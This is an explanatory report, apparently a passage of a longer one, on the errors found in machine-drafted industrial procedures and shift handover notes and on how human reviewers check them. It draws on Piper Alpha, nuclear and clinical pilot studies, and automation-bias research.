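# How industrial operators check machine-drafted procedures and handover notes

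## What are procedures and handover notes for, and how do machines now draft them?

In the process industries, a procedure is the approved written list of steps for a task such as starting a pump or isolating a vessel. A handover note is the written account of plant state and unfinished work that one shift leaves for the next. Refineries, chemical plants and nuclear power stations depend on both. Operators act on these documents, and the term here covers anyone trained to run or maintain the plant, in the control room or in the field.

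Some plants and their suppliers have begun writing first drafts of technical documents with language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce new text on request. Trained staff then review the drafts. Text that starts this way is machine-drafted, no matter who edits it afterwards.

Reviewers' beliefs about who or what wrote a text may affect how they check it. The perceived author is whoever or whatever the reader thinks wrote the text. A source label is a visible statement that a machine or a person wrote all or part of the text. No published experiment seems to have had plant operators review the same procedure or handover note under a human label and under a machine label. The nearest evidence comes from process-control and cockpit simulators, and from medicine, translation, code review, teaching and police reports. How well it applies to a plant depends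 on who the readers were and what they had to check.

### What the two documents do

A refinery's procedures cover steady running, changes between operating states, and the response to abnormal or hazardous conditions (Cattarin, *Procedure management in refinery operations*, 2026). A procedure for starting a pump might have the operator confirm that all maintenance on the pump and its relief valve is complete, open the suction valve, start the motor and then slowly open the discharge valve. The order matters because starting a pump with its valves in the wrong position can wreck it or release its contents. Typically an engineer or senior operator writes the procedure, colleagues from operations, engineering and safety review it, and a manager approves it. Operators may then work from that version for years.

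Cattarin, who works for the software vendor Octave and so has a commercial interest in criticizing paper procedures, attributes 42.7% of procedural failures to situations that the procedure does not cover. Another 29% involve procedures that people did not follow. If those figures are roughly right, the most common fault in a procedure is an omission, which a reviewer who reads only the text will struggle to notice.

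Checking a procedure at approval is a different job from checking it at the point of use. The reviewer at approval works at a desk with the drawings, the manufacturer's manuals and the previous version, and has to judge whether the steps will be right every time someone follows them. A mistake the reviewer misses stays in the document and can mislead every crew that uses it. The operator at the point of use has to judge whether the steps fit the plant as it is today. At the equipment, the operator can notice that a tag number in the procedure does not match the tag on the valve, a mismatch the reviewer may not be able to see from a desk. But the operator may have only minutes, rarely has the source documents to hand, and works in a culture that expects people to follow approved steps.

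Problems that operators notice in the field do not always get corrected in the official procedures. At the Fredericia refinery in Denmark, before its operator Crossbridge Energy modernised the system in 2021, staff printed procedures for field use and wrote corrections on the working copies. Cattarin reports that nobody systematically gathered those corrections into the master documents. An error could therefore remain in the approved text even when it was well known on the unit.

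A handover note is used for a much shorter time than a procedure. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, the panel operator and shift supervisor in a traditional control room record key events in a register or spreadsheet and pass it to the incoming shift. *Shift handover*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides a handover into three parts: the outgoing staff prepare, the two sides exchange the information, and the incoming staff cross-check it as they take over the task. HSE wants the exchange to be face to face, two-way, and both spoken and written.

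Traditionally, nobody approves a handover note before it reaches its reader. The first person to review it is the person about to act on it, and they have to do so at shift change, when everybody is busy. The notes are also often poor. The Journal of Petroleum Technology cites baseline reviews in which 80% of facility logbooks were unstructured and failed to capture key information, sometimes because the writer had buried it among unimportant details. These problems are a clear reason to have a machine organise the material.

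### Piper Alpha

Occidental operated Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. On 6 July 1988 it exploded and burned, killing 167 people: 165 of the 226 on board and two crew members of a rescue boat. Most of the physical evidence sank to the sea bed, so the public inquiry under Lord Cullen could establish only the most likely sequence of events. Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* and the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) both retell the events from the inquiry's findings.

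The platform had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a flammable liquid (here mostly propane) that separates out of natural gas. One pump ran while the other was on standby. On 6 July pump A was out of service for work on its motor coupling, but the work had not yet started. That job had a permit to work, the form that authorises a maintenance job and records its status. Under a second permit, a crew had removed pump A's pressure relief valve. They had almost certainly closed the open pipe with a blind flange, a plain metal plate, but nobody had leak-tested it.

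The day shift ended with the valve still off because no crane was available to lift it back into place, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. The crew left the rest of the job for the next day. The maintenance supervisor took the permit to the control room and found the process staff deep in conversation. The supervisor wrote "SUSP", for "suspended", on the permit and left it on the desk.

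At the shift change the two crews discussed the work on the pump, but nobody mentioned the valve or had recorded it in the control-room log or the maintenance log. The two permits did not refer to each other. Staff in the safety office filed suspended permits by trade, not by location, so even an operator who went to look might have missed the second one. The plant's layout was little help, because the valve's position was about 8 metres above the pump and 15 metres to the side.

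At about 21.45 pump B tripped and would not restart. The night shift needed a working pump to keep production going. They knew that pump A was down for maintenance but that the work had not begun, so bringing it back into service was reasonable given that information. It appears that they did so, and condensate escaped from the loose flange. As little as 30 kilograms over thirty seconds may have been enough to cause the first explosion, at about 22.00. That explosion ruptured an oil line. The large gas lines connecting Piper Alpha to other installations then failed at about 22.20, 22.50 and 23.20.

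Other factors also contributed to the death toll. The fire pumps were on manual start to protect divers, smoke covered the helideck within about a minute, and neighbouring platforms went on pumping oil for up to an hour. But if one more sentence had reached the night shift, they would have had a strong reason to leave pump A alone. HSE draws the same lesson, and the Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 10* lists poor communication, especially at shift handover, as a key contributor to the accidents at the Texas City refinery and the Buncefield fuel depot too.

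As far as the accounts show, what the night shift knew about pump A was true but incomplete. A left-out item is an important fact that is in the source material but missing from the text. Such items are hard to check for because they leave no suspicious sentence for a reader to notice.

Whether a machine-drafted note would have helped depends almost entirely on its inputs. A summary of the two logs alone would have been tidier but had the same omission. If the software had also been given both permits, it might have mentioned the pump and its missing valve in the same paragraph, whereas the filing system had not linked them.

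### Automation bias and the errors that come with it

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Suppose software drafts a handover note from the permit register. The shift supervisor finds the note sensible and approves it without opening the register, because the software has already gone through it. She has shown automation bias even if the note has no errors, because the term describes how she reached her decision.

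A reader who acts on incorrect machine output makes a commission error. For example, a drafted procedure for draining a vessel might name valve 102 where the drawing shows valve 103, leading the operator to open the wrong valve.

An omission error is a reader's failure to notice a problem because the machine did not point it out. For example, a pump's bearing temperature has been climbing for a week, but the draft assessment of the pump doesn't mention it. The engineer reviewing the draft has the temperature trend on another screen and never looks at it. That failure to look is the omission error. It is separate from the fault in the draft, the left-out item, because an engineer who checked the trend would have made no error with the same draft.

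A related term, complacency, means checking a machine less often than its reliability and the stakes justify. A short check does not prove complacency, because ten seconds may be a sensible amount of time for an operator to spend on the routine output of a very reliable system.

### How a machine draft comes about

A machine-drafted handover note is based on the shift log, the alarm list, open work orders and stored instrument readings, while a procedure is based on older procedures, drawings and equipment manuals. In a common design, the software searches these records for passages relevant to the task, then passes them to a language model with an instruction, and the model writes a draft. Someone who knows the plant reviews and edits the draft, and someone with authority signs it.

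The most instructive case is a pilot from Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory with a long-running programme to help existing nuclear stations cut their costs. American stations log problems, from leaks to broken office chairs, in condition reports, and experienced staff spend tens of hours going through them, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. For some of these problems, an engineer must write an evaluation. The pilot concerned these evaluations, which are not procedures or handover notes but are similar in that someone compiles them from plant records and other people rely on them.

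Idaho National Laboratory's *Enabling Work Reduction Opportunities through Digital Modernization* (2024), a December slide deck, describes how one station handles reported problems. An operator reports a problem, a committee decides what happens next, and an engineer writes the evaluation. In a pilot, a chatbot drafted the evaluation, and an experienced team from engineering and operations validated it. A vendor with a background in nuclear power built the chatbot, and the station supplied completed work orders, procedures, design documents, manufacturers' manuals, safety evaluation reports, letters from vendors and earlier evaluations of the same kind. The station did not change its existing processes. The slides do not name the station, but it may be the two-unit reference plant, owned by the power company Luminant, that Idaho National Laboratory (2024) describes elsewhere in the same line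 of research.

The laboratory reports that the tool could write "technically accurate drafts" and that staff could produce reports much faster, but it gives no measurements for either claim. Its closing slide lists questions for possible future research, including how much time the tool saved, how much time an error adds, and how anyone would know whether the content of a draft is right or wrong. If nobody has settled that last question, the accuracy claim rests on readers' impressions of the drafts.

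The way the pilot saved time also makes the drafts harder to review. The laboratory attributes the speed to staff no longer having to do "extensive research" through old records. That research also prepared the engineer to judge the report, because somebody who has just read six years of work orders on a valve will notice a wrong sentence about it. The reviewer of a machine draft starts without that knowledge and must either do the search, which loses much of the saving, or judge the draft by whether it sounds right. Relying on whether it sounds right is automation bias as defined above, and leaving the process unchanged does nothing to discourage it. This doesn't show that the drafts were bad, but reviewing them was a different task from the review it replaced, and nobody reported testing how well people did it.

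Researchers at the same laboratory had been more cautious a few months earlier. In *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence*, Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues (2024) broke maintenance work at a nuclear station into individual decisions and actions, from the first screening of a problem to the paperwork after the job, and assigned each a time and cost. They estimated that AI could automate 131 steps and save $14.5 million per reactor unit per year, and that it could almost wholly automate planning, the phase in which staff assemble the work package. But they judged that the tools for generating and reviewing text were not yet fully developed, validated or ready for deployment. Language models have improved a great deal since August 2024, so that judgment of the tools is probably out of date.

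The breakdown of the savings has held up better. In this analysis, the largest saving, about $4.0 million per unit per year, came from having the machine do the reviewing. Much of the financial case for AI in plant paperwork therefore comes from having humans check less, in addition to producing drafts faster.

The US government has also adopted the draft-then-review model for nuclear safety analyses, a weightier kind of document. A spokesperson for the Department of Energy's nuclear office said that it intends to use AI to write drafts and shift experts' work to refining and reviewing them, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). In the project behind that statement, the team gave the software three safety analyses written by human experts, along with federal regulations and the nuclear regulator's document archive, and had it write a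 safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, studied this kind of drafting at Idaho National Laboratory. Experts review such documents at length before anyone relies on them, so they are a less demanding test of human checking than a note that an operator reads at six in the morning.

XMPro's *Shift Handover Briefing Agent* is one of the products that draft handover notes. According to the vendor, it collects production data, maintenance records and safety logs, drafts a briefing on safety status, equipment condition and open actions, and holds it until a supervisor approves it. XMPro expects the supervisor's review to take five to ten minutes, compared with twenty to forty-five minutes to compile the briefing by hand. These are the vendor's own figures and aren't tied to a named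 plant, but they indicate how much checking it expects supervisors to do.

The design also changes how staff prepare for the handover. In HSE's scheme, the outgoing staff do the preparation, which makes them go back over the shift and decide what matters. A supervisor who approves a compiled draft can skip some of that review. If an operator heard or smelt something on a round but never typed it into any system, the next shift will learn of it only if somebody remembers to add it.

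### How much plants use it

The broadest count comes from the nuclear industry, where *AI in Nuclear Operations*, by the consultancy ScottMadden, reports more than 60 AI deployments across more than ten US operators. The count draws partly on a survey with Idaho National Laboratory that finished in February 2026, and it includes everything from pilots to tools in daily production use. About 60% of the deployments are in active use but have no quantified operating benefit. Engineers and managers say the tools save time, but few utilities can put a value on the savings. ScottMadden sells advice on this subject, so it has a reason to describe the field as busy but in need of guidance, though it has little reason to understate the benefits.

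The uses it lists include searching documents and procedures, sorting condition reports, planning outages and preparing material for regulators, but not drafting operating procedures or handover notes. The tools described in other accounts don't draft these documents either. The American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) reports that Pacific Gas and Electric brought in the firm Atomic Canyon at its Diablo Canyon station to sort through millions of documents and help plan for licensing requirements. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* describes an AI assistant that predicts steam disturbances and gives operators early warning. The Abu Dhabi National Oil Company's handover project, which began in 2018, replaced free-form logs with structured digital ones that people still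 filled in.

Routine machine drafting of procedures and handover notes looks rare among the uses that companies announce, but it could be much more common than those announcements suggest. ScottMadden describes utilities that give their whole workforce a general assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot, and plant engineers who build their own tools. An engineer with that kind of access can have a model write the first draft of a procedure, and the utility would count the engineer, if at all, as one more user of an office program. The procedure would then go through approval under the engineer's name, and the operator who used it would have no reason to think that anyone else had written it.

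## What mistakes does machine-drafted technical text contain?

Machine-drafted text can contain at least six kinds of mistake that matter in a plant. It can assert something that its source material does not contain (an unsupported statement, often called a hallucination). It can leave out something the source does contain, the kind of mistake that mattered at Piper Alpha. It can also give a wrong value or equipment tag, put steps in the wrong order or lose a condition attached to one of them, fill a gap with generic text that ignores the local plant, or misdescribe a drawing.

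Nobody seems to have published a count of the errors in machine-drafted operating procedures or handover notes. Researchers have audited related industrial documents, mostly in small demonstrations that show which kinds of error occur. Clinical researchers have counted errors more carefully, often in notes that the next doctor relies on much as the next shift relies on a handover note. Most of these audits tested models from 2023 to 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the audits are better evidence about the kinds of error than about current rates.

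### An invented example

Suppose a plant has two identical pumps, A and B, and normally runs one while the other stands by. The night shift keeps this log:

1. 18.10. Took over. Pump A running, pump B on standby. Auto-start still off, so start the standby by hand.
2. 20.40. High vibration alarm on pump A. Cleared after four minutes.
3. 21.15. Vibration alarm again. Started pump B, stopped pump A.
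4. 21.50. Issued permit 4417 for fitter to inspect pump A coupling.
5. 22.30. Closed valves 112 and 113 to isolate pump A. Drain route on attached drawing.
6. 23.45. Sampled tank 305. Do not start transfer to tank 310 until lab passes the sample.
7. 01.20. Faint solvent smell at pump B seal. Gas test clear.
8. 02.00. Tank 305 level 71%.
9. 03.20. Smell at pump B seal again, stronger. Gas test clear. Recheck every hour.
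10. 05.30. Fitter back on day shift. Permit 4417 still open.

On the attached drawing, pump A's drain line runs to a closed drain tank. On the way it crosses the line to the flare without joining it. From the log and the drawing, a language model writes this note:

> Pump A tripped on high vibration at 21.15 and pump B is now in service. If pump B stops, the standby pump will start automatically. Pump A is isolated at valves 112 and 131 for a coupling inspection under permit 4417, which remains open, and its casing drains to the flare. Tank 305 is at 71%. Day shift should start the transfer to tank 310 and obtain the laboratory result for the sample taken at 23.45.

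The note's first sentence describes pump A as having tripped, which means shutting down automatically, but an operator stopped it. The isolation valve is listed as 131 instead of 113. The last sentence reverses two steps and omits the condition that the sample must pass before the transfer starts. The standby pump is described as starting automatically, as it would at many plants, but that function is switched off at this one. The drain is shown going to the flare line, which only crosses it on the drawing, when it actually goes to the closed tank. The note also omits the worsening smell at the seal of the only pump still running.

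Everything else in the note is correct, and the note is easier to read than the log. A careful reader could catch the standby error from the note alone, because the only pump that could be the standby is the one the note describes as isolated. The reader would have to check the log to catch the wrong valve and the drawing to catch the wrong drain route.

### Unsupported statements

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory found several errors of this sort when they tested an AI system on a nuclear station's documents. A US station that wants to raise its licensed power must support its application with facts from its technical specifications, which set its operating limits, and from related safety documents. In *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025) loaded 6,662 pages for the Joseph M. Farley station into a system that searches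 for relevant passages and has a model answer from them. They asked questions that someone drafting an application would need to answer, and compared the replies with facts from the station's own application.

The paper describes five types of failure, with one worked case for each. The cases were built to demonstrate the failures, so there is no error rate to report. They used Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model from 2024, although the introduction names the larger GPT-4o.

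In one case the researchers asked whether the containment spray system raises or lowers peak pressure in an accident. The model correctly answered that it lowers it, but expanded MSLB, the abbreviation for "main steam line break", as "Minor Stationary Leak". The prompt included instructions not to invent information and to say "I don't know" when unsure. In another case, with the same prompt, the researchers asked what MSLB meant, and the model answered that it did not know. The instruction worked when the missing fact was the whole question but failed when it was a detail in the answer to a different question. This is only one pair of cases, but handover notes and procedures consist largely of such details.

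Mapes and colleagues also count the "I don't know" as a failure. In a plant document, it would be the least harmful of the five because the reader can see the gap.

In two of the other three cases, the main claims in the model's answer were right. In one, the model gave the correct design pressure for the containment building but attributed it to a table that does not contain it. In the other, the search returned an irrelevant passage and the model answered from what it had learned in training. Its account of the spray system agreed with the station's documents, but the drafter had no passage to cite. A reviewer who knew the plant well could approve both answers without noticing that the evidence was missing.

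Models also supply reasons that nobody recorded. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise simulated patient records in the winter of 2023–24. One summary said the doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. A plant note that gave the wrong reason for closing a valve would be just as plausible, and the next shift could reopen the valve once that reason no longer applied.

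Turning everyday language into technical terms can have a similar effect. In a simulation in Dubai in March 2025, a psychiatrist asked a patient about hearing voices, and the software wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist liked the translation, but Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues point out in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (2026) that such wording can imply a specific assessment that the clinician never made. If an operator logs that a flange looks dry and the draft reports a satisfactory leak test, the next shift will believe that someone pressure-tested it.

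### Left-out items

The largest clinical pilot found omissions more often than any other error. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report the physicians' ratings of 356 of those drafts:

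| Problem in the draft | Notes affected | Notes where the physician rated it a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Left-out item | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Unsupported statement | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Of the notes, 68% had no problems, and 19 (5.3%) had at least one that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Unsupported statements were less common than omissions but more often dangerous.

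The count of omissions partly reflects the physicians' preferences. The survey asked whether the draft lacked anything they would have included, and they gave 28 of the 64 omissions the lowest severity rating above zero. The physicians were volunteers judging drafts about their own patients, usually within a day. They had been in the room, so their count of omissions should be fairly complete. A reviewer of plant documents, however, often has only the draft and whatever records the software used.

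Unsupported statements seem to have declined more than omissions in newer models. The review *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study in which Grolleau and colleagues examined clinical summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. Of 100 summaries, 2 contained unsupported statements and 25 had omissions.

Models sometimes omit important information because of how they were instructed. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated, potentially fatal finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (air trapped under pressure around a lung). Shin gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, and the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when told to report everything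 clinically significant, but in only 8% (GPT-4o) to 53% of scenarios when told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule.

Shin answers the objection that the models were only following instructions by arguing that the same is true of people who miss something obvious while concentrating on a set task. Whatever the reason for the omission, the reader of a handover note doesn't see the finding. The scenarios were artificial, other models judged the answers, and the effect was weaker in a parallel set about driving. Still, the result gives plants a reason to check their templates. If the software has to fill in a heading for each pump and tank, it may leave out a smell that fits under no heading.

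### Wrong values and tags

The closest clinical equivalent of a shift handover is the handover from an operating room to intensive care. Jalilian, Barra and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, built a prototype that drafts structured notes from spoken handovers using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast model from 2025. Two clinicians read five simulated handovers aloud, and all five notes had errors, 18 in total. Seven were wrong outputs, five were omissions, three were correct statements under the wrong heading, and three were additions.

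In one note, the speaker said phenylephrine and the software wrote ephedrine. Both drugs raise blood pressure, so the sentence still made sense. In the same way, a reader without the log would not notice valve 131 written in place of valve 113. In another note, the speaker called a blood loss "minimal" and the software wrote "minimal (~50 mL)". The invented figure made the note look more exact.

Jalilian and colleagues attribute most of the errors to speech recognition, which had trouble with medical terms and with differences in how people spoke. A tool that works from typed logs would avoid those errors. One that listens to the spoken handover, or to an operator dictating next to a running compressor, would probably do worse than the prototype did in a quiet room. Five notes are too few to estimate the error rate reliably.

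Some wrong values come from calculation errors. In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, published in May 2025, a model drafted 25 German hospital summaries with an average of 2.84 mistakes each. It had to calculate the patient's age from two dates and got it wrong in a third of the summaries. A current model is much less likely to make that mistake. Plant software can rule out such mistakes by calculating running hours or days since the last test before the model writes anything, which is essentially the fix the German team proposed.

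### Generic text

In the remaining Farley case, the model repeated generic text. Mapes and colleagues asked for the containment's design pressure, and the search found the standard document for that type of reactor, which gives 55 pounds per square inch in square brackets. The brackets probably mark a number for each station to replace with its own. Farley's own safety report gives 54. The model answered 55 without the brackets, which slightly overstated a safety limit and removed the only sign that the figure was a placeholder.

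Without local documents, everything a model writes about a plant is generic. Hildebrandt and Arigi work at the Institute for Energy Technology in Halden, Norway, which studies how people run nuclear plants. For *From Checklists to Chatbots* (2025), they deliberately gave Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model of that year, no plant data. They had it invent two accidents in which a tube bursts inside a steam generator, then write a human reliability analysis, which works out where operators could fail in each accident and how likely that is. The model had to follow a method from the US nuclear regulator, and two experts in that method reviewed the result.

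The accident scenarios were technically coherent, with believable alarms and complications, but the pressures for starting emergency cooling and closing the steam lines may have come from two different plant designs. The analysis was weaker because it omitted the narrative, timeline and task analysis, which the method requires before anyone lists possible failures. It also split actions that analysts normally treat together, used "teamwork" where the method uses "interteam coordination", and named "dominant" failure modes although nobody had calculated any probabilities.

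A tool with access to the station's procedures and the regulator's manual would avoid some of these faults. The missing steps are still a concern, because the analysis had all the expected headings and it took specialists in this method to notice the gaps.

A model that has the local record can still misread it by giving words their general meaning instead of the plant's. *Plant Memory* (2026) describes a test from October 2026 in which gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, extracted information from 399 maintenance work orders. It identified how the equipment had failed in 55.4% of them, compared with 88.9% for a set of hand-written rules. Some orders had the work type "Preventive" although they recorded parts that had worn out. The model took the word literally and classed the failures as planned work. When the researchers let it override the rules, 99 failures disappeared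 from the plant's history.

The work orders were synthetic, and the model ran on a low reasoning setting. The researchers acknowledge that the rules might lose their advantage on text from a real plant. But every plant gives some words its own meanings, which new engineers learn by asking.

A model may also diagnose a fault correctly and then recommend an action that conflicts with a procedure or exceeds the operator's authority. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing industrial AI advice, addresses this problem by checking each proposed action against a profile of the particular plant. So far it has two such profiles and gives no general failure rate.

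### Lost conditions and wrong step order

Summaries get shorter partly by dropping conditions. Two of the Davis drafts were clearer than what the physician had said, but they changed the instructions. One said "take for one month" where the physician had said to continue a drug only under certain conditions. The other told the patient to have blood taken in a week, when the physician had meant a week before the next visit.

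A wrong detail can do more harm in a procedure than in a summary, because it can spoil every step that follows. *How2Everything* (2026), a project for evaluating the instructions that models write, classes such details as critical failures. One example is a lentil recipe that calls for 30 minutes of soaking where the reference recipe calls for eight hours. No step looks odd, so a cook who had never made the dish would not notice the mistake.

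Many maintenance procedures are flowcharts whose arrows show both the order of the steps and the conditions. Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026), in *FlowExtract*, tested how well software could recover them from Dutch troubleshooting charts at a household appliance factory. They scored seven charts using F1, which combines the share of proposed items that are right with the share of real items found. A perfect score is 1.

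| Part of the chart | FlowExtract | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Arrows | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Qwen2-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B, two small open models from 2024 that take both pictures and text, recovered almost none of the arrows. The researchers' own system, FlowExtract, detects arrowheads and traces the lines back from them. Of the arrows it proposed, 85.5% were right, but it found only 54.6% of those on the charts. It assigned the correct "yes", "no" or blank label to only 73.8% of the arrows it detected. A technician who follows a mislabelled arrow carries out steps meant for a different fault.

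Gil de Avalle and colleagues also cite an earlier test on 13,858 flowcharts in which larger models, including GPT-4V and Claude 3, scored below 0.30 on arrows. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would surely do better, but nobody seems to have measured how much better on real maintenance charts.

### Misread drawings

A piping and instrumentation diagram shows how a process plant's pipes, valves and instruments connect. It is the main input to a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through the diagram section by section, asks what would happen if the flow or pressure were wrong, and records the causes, consequences and safeguards on a worksheet.

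Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave the same diagram and prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini, and compared the resulting worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert version, but only 19% to 37% of their hazard scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At those rates, a worksheet of that length would contain roughly 6 to 13 valid ones. The suggested safeguards relied heavily on procedures, so the worksheets offered little variety in how to reduce risk.

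The similarity score shows that a draft's resemblance to an expert's means little. The test doesn't show how many of the invalid scenarios came from misreading the diagram and how many from reasoning poorly about a correctly read one. The study appeared in February 2026, but GPT-4o dates from 2024.

More recent tests suggest that models are still worse at perceiving images than at reasoning about them. In *StateSight* (August 2026), a test of spatial puzzles, the largest group of errors came from misperceiving the image, ahead of faulty reasoning. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026) compares models answering directly with the same models working in a loop, where they can take several steps before answering. Over 387 tasks, the loop cut mistakes about what an object or person was by 19%, from 181 to 147. It hardly changed the number of mistakes in which a model assumed that two things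 overlapping in a flat picture also lined up in space, which went from 102 to 101. Neither test used engineering drawings. Plant diagrams have standard symbols, which should make them easier to read than photographs, but they are also full of lines that cross without joining.

### How many notes contain an error?

A low error rate per sentence can still affect a large share of notes. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report the lowest widely cited rate in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write 450 notes from recorded mock consultations, under 18 set-ups. Two doctors checked each note sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.5%) were unsupported. The doctors judged that 44% of those could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The notes also left out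 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, but only 17% of those omissions were that serious.

Suppose every sentence in a 40-sentence note has a 1.5% chance of being unsupported, and that errors are independent, so that one bad sentence makes another no more likely. The chance that all 40 are supported is 0.985 multiplied by itself 40 times:

0.985⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

The note therefore has about a 45% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement. A control room that receives two notes a day would get an average of nearly one such note a day.

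Errors in a draft are probably not independent, however. A draft that wrongly includes a trip of pump A may also include a cause for the trip and steps for resetting the pump. Errors also cluster where the source is ambiguous or badly written. If 1.5% of sentences are unsupported, a 40-sentence note contains an average of 0.6 unsupported sentences, however they are distributed. If they always came in threes, only about 18% of notes would contain any, but each of those would contain at least three. With the same average, the share of notes containing errors could be as low as 1.5%, if every sentence in those notes were unsupported, or as high as 60%, if no note had more than one error.

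Asgari and colleagues' results show that the number of errors also depends on how the model is set up. With one prompt, 25 notes had 9 unsupported sentences in total. When the researchers added a step in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, 25 notes had 54. If the errors fell at random among the notes, about 30% of notes would be affected in the first case and 88% in the second. A plant uses one set-up at a time, so an average over 18 set-ups may not match the error rate of any tool in use.

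There are other reasons not to treat 1.5% as typical. The researchers worked for Tortus AI, which sells this kind of software, and they were refining the prompts as they went. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a March 2026 reporting checklist for such studies, published rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. But the 2 affected summaries in 100 from Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest a newer model can do far better than 45%, at least on clinical text.

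### Are machine errors more frequent than human ones?

Shemtob and colleagues made the most direct comparison between machine and human summaries. Seven family doctors wrote 70 simulated patient records. For each record, GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written it each produced a summary of about 100 words. Three other doctors from the group then rated each summary against the full record. In their comments, they identified 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'.

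On those numbers, the machine made errors no more often than the doctors did. But the numbers are small, and allowing for chance alone, the machine's true error rate could be anywhere from less than half the doctors' rate to about twice it. The doctors were also writing a kind of summary they don't normally write.

The summaries differed more in their choice of content. The machine's were less likely to omit important information and much more likely to include unnecessary material. Raters agreed that a summary had nothing superfluous in 92% of ratings for the doctors' summaries and 41% for the machine's. They gave the doctors' summaries slightly higher marks overall, 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00. Nobody had told the raters who wrote each summary, but they guessed correctly 90% of the time, so their opinion of machines could have affected the marks.

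That balance between omission and padding may not hold for other tools. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compares 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital in April 2025. The machine's versions were less complete than the doctors' but more concise, and about equally correct. Whether a draft leaves things out or buries them probably depends a good deal on the length and format the software has to produce.

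Machine-drafted notes did worse in emergency medicine. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, trained a small version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, on the handover notes that one New York hospital uses when it admits emergency patients. Three senior emergency physicians reviewed 50 cases and found a 9.6% rate of incorrectness in the model's notes, compared with 2.0% in notes written by physicians. Few of the model's errors were invented facts. More often, it connected correct facts wrongly. The reviewers judged this faulty logic a substantial risk to the patient in 7% of their ratings of the model's notes, and in none of their ratings of the physician-written notes.

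People and machines also tend to leave out the same things. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, published in October 2025, reports an audit of 50 machine drafts that found six omissions. Six physicians had written 36 notes by hand for those patients, and 21 of these lacked the same item. The researchers took this as a sign that the items were unimportant, though people can also overlook the same important item. The one unsupported statement in the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied.

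Asgari and colleagues found that clinicians writing notes from the same kind of transcript made slightly more unsupported statements than the model but left out less.

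## How do experienced operators decide how much to check?

Operators rarely know in advance how often a source makes mistakes, so they find out by using it. The longer a gauge, a colleague or a program has been right, the less they check it. This saves time and is mostly sensible, but it means that people tend to be checking least when a reliable source makes an error.

Psychologists have studied the problem since the early 1990s, mostly by giving people an automated aid that is nearly always right and then making it fail. The aids issued alarms and diagnoses, not written drafts, and many of the participants were students. But the participants faced the same choice as a supervisor who can accept a machine-drafted handover note or open the records behind it.

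### The cockpit experiments

In 1992 Mosier, Palmer and Degani had pilots deal with a simulated engine fire. Some used an automated checklist that wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of these pilots shut it down, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights that included opportunities for omission and commission errors. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reports that some of the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not. Plants should therefore be wary of relying on reviewers' own predictions of how carefully they would check a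 draft.

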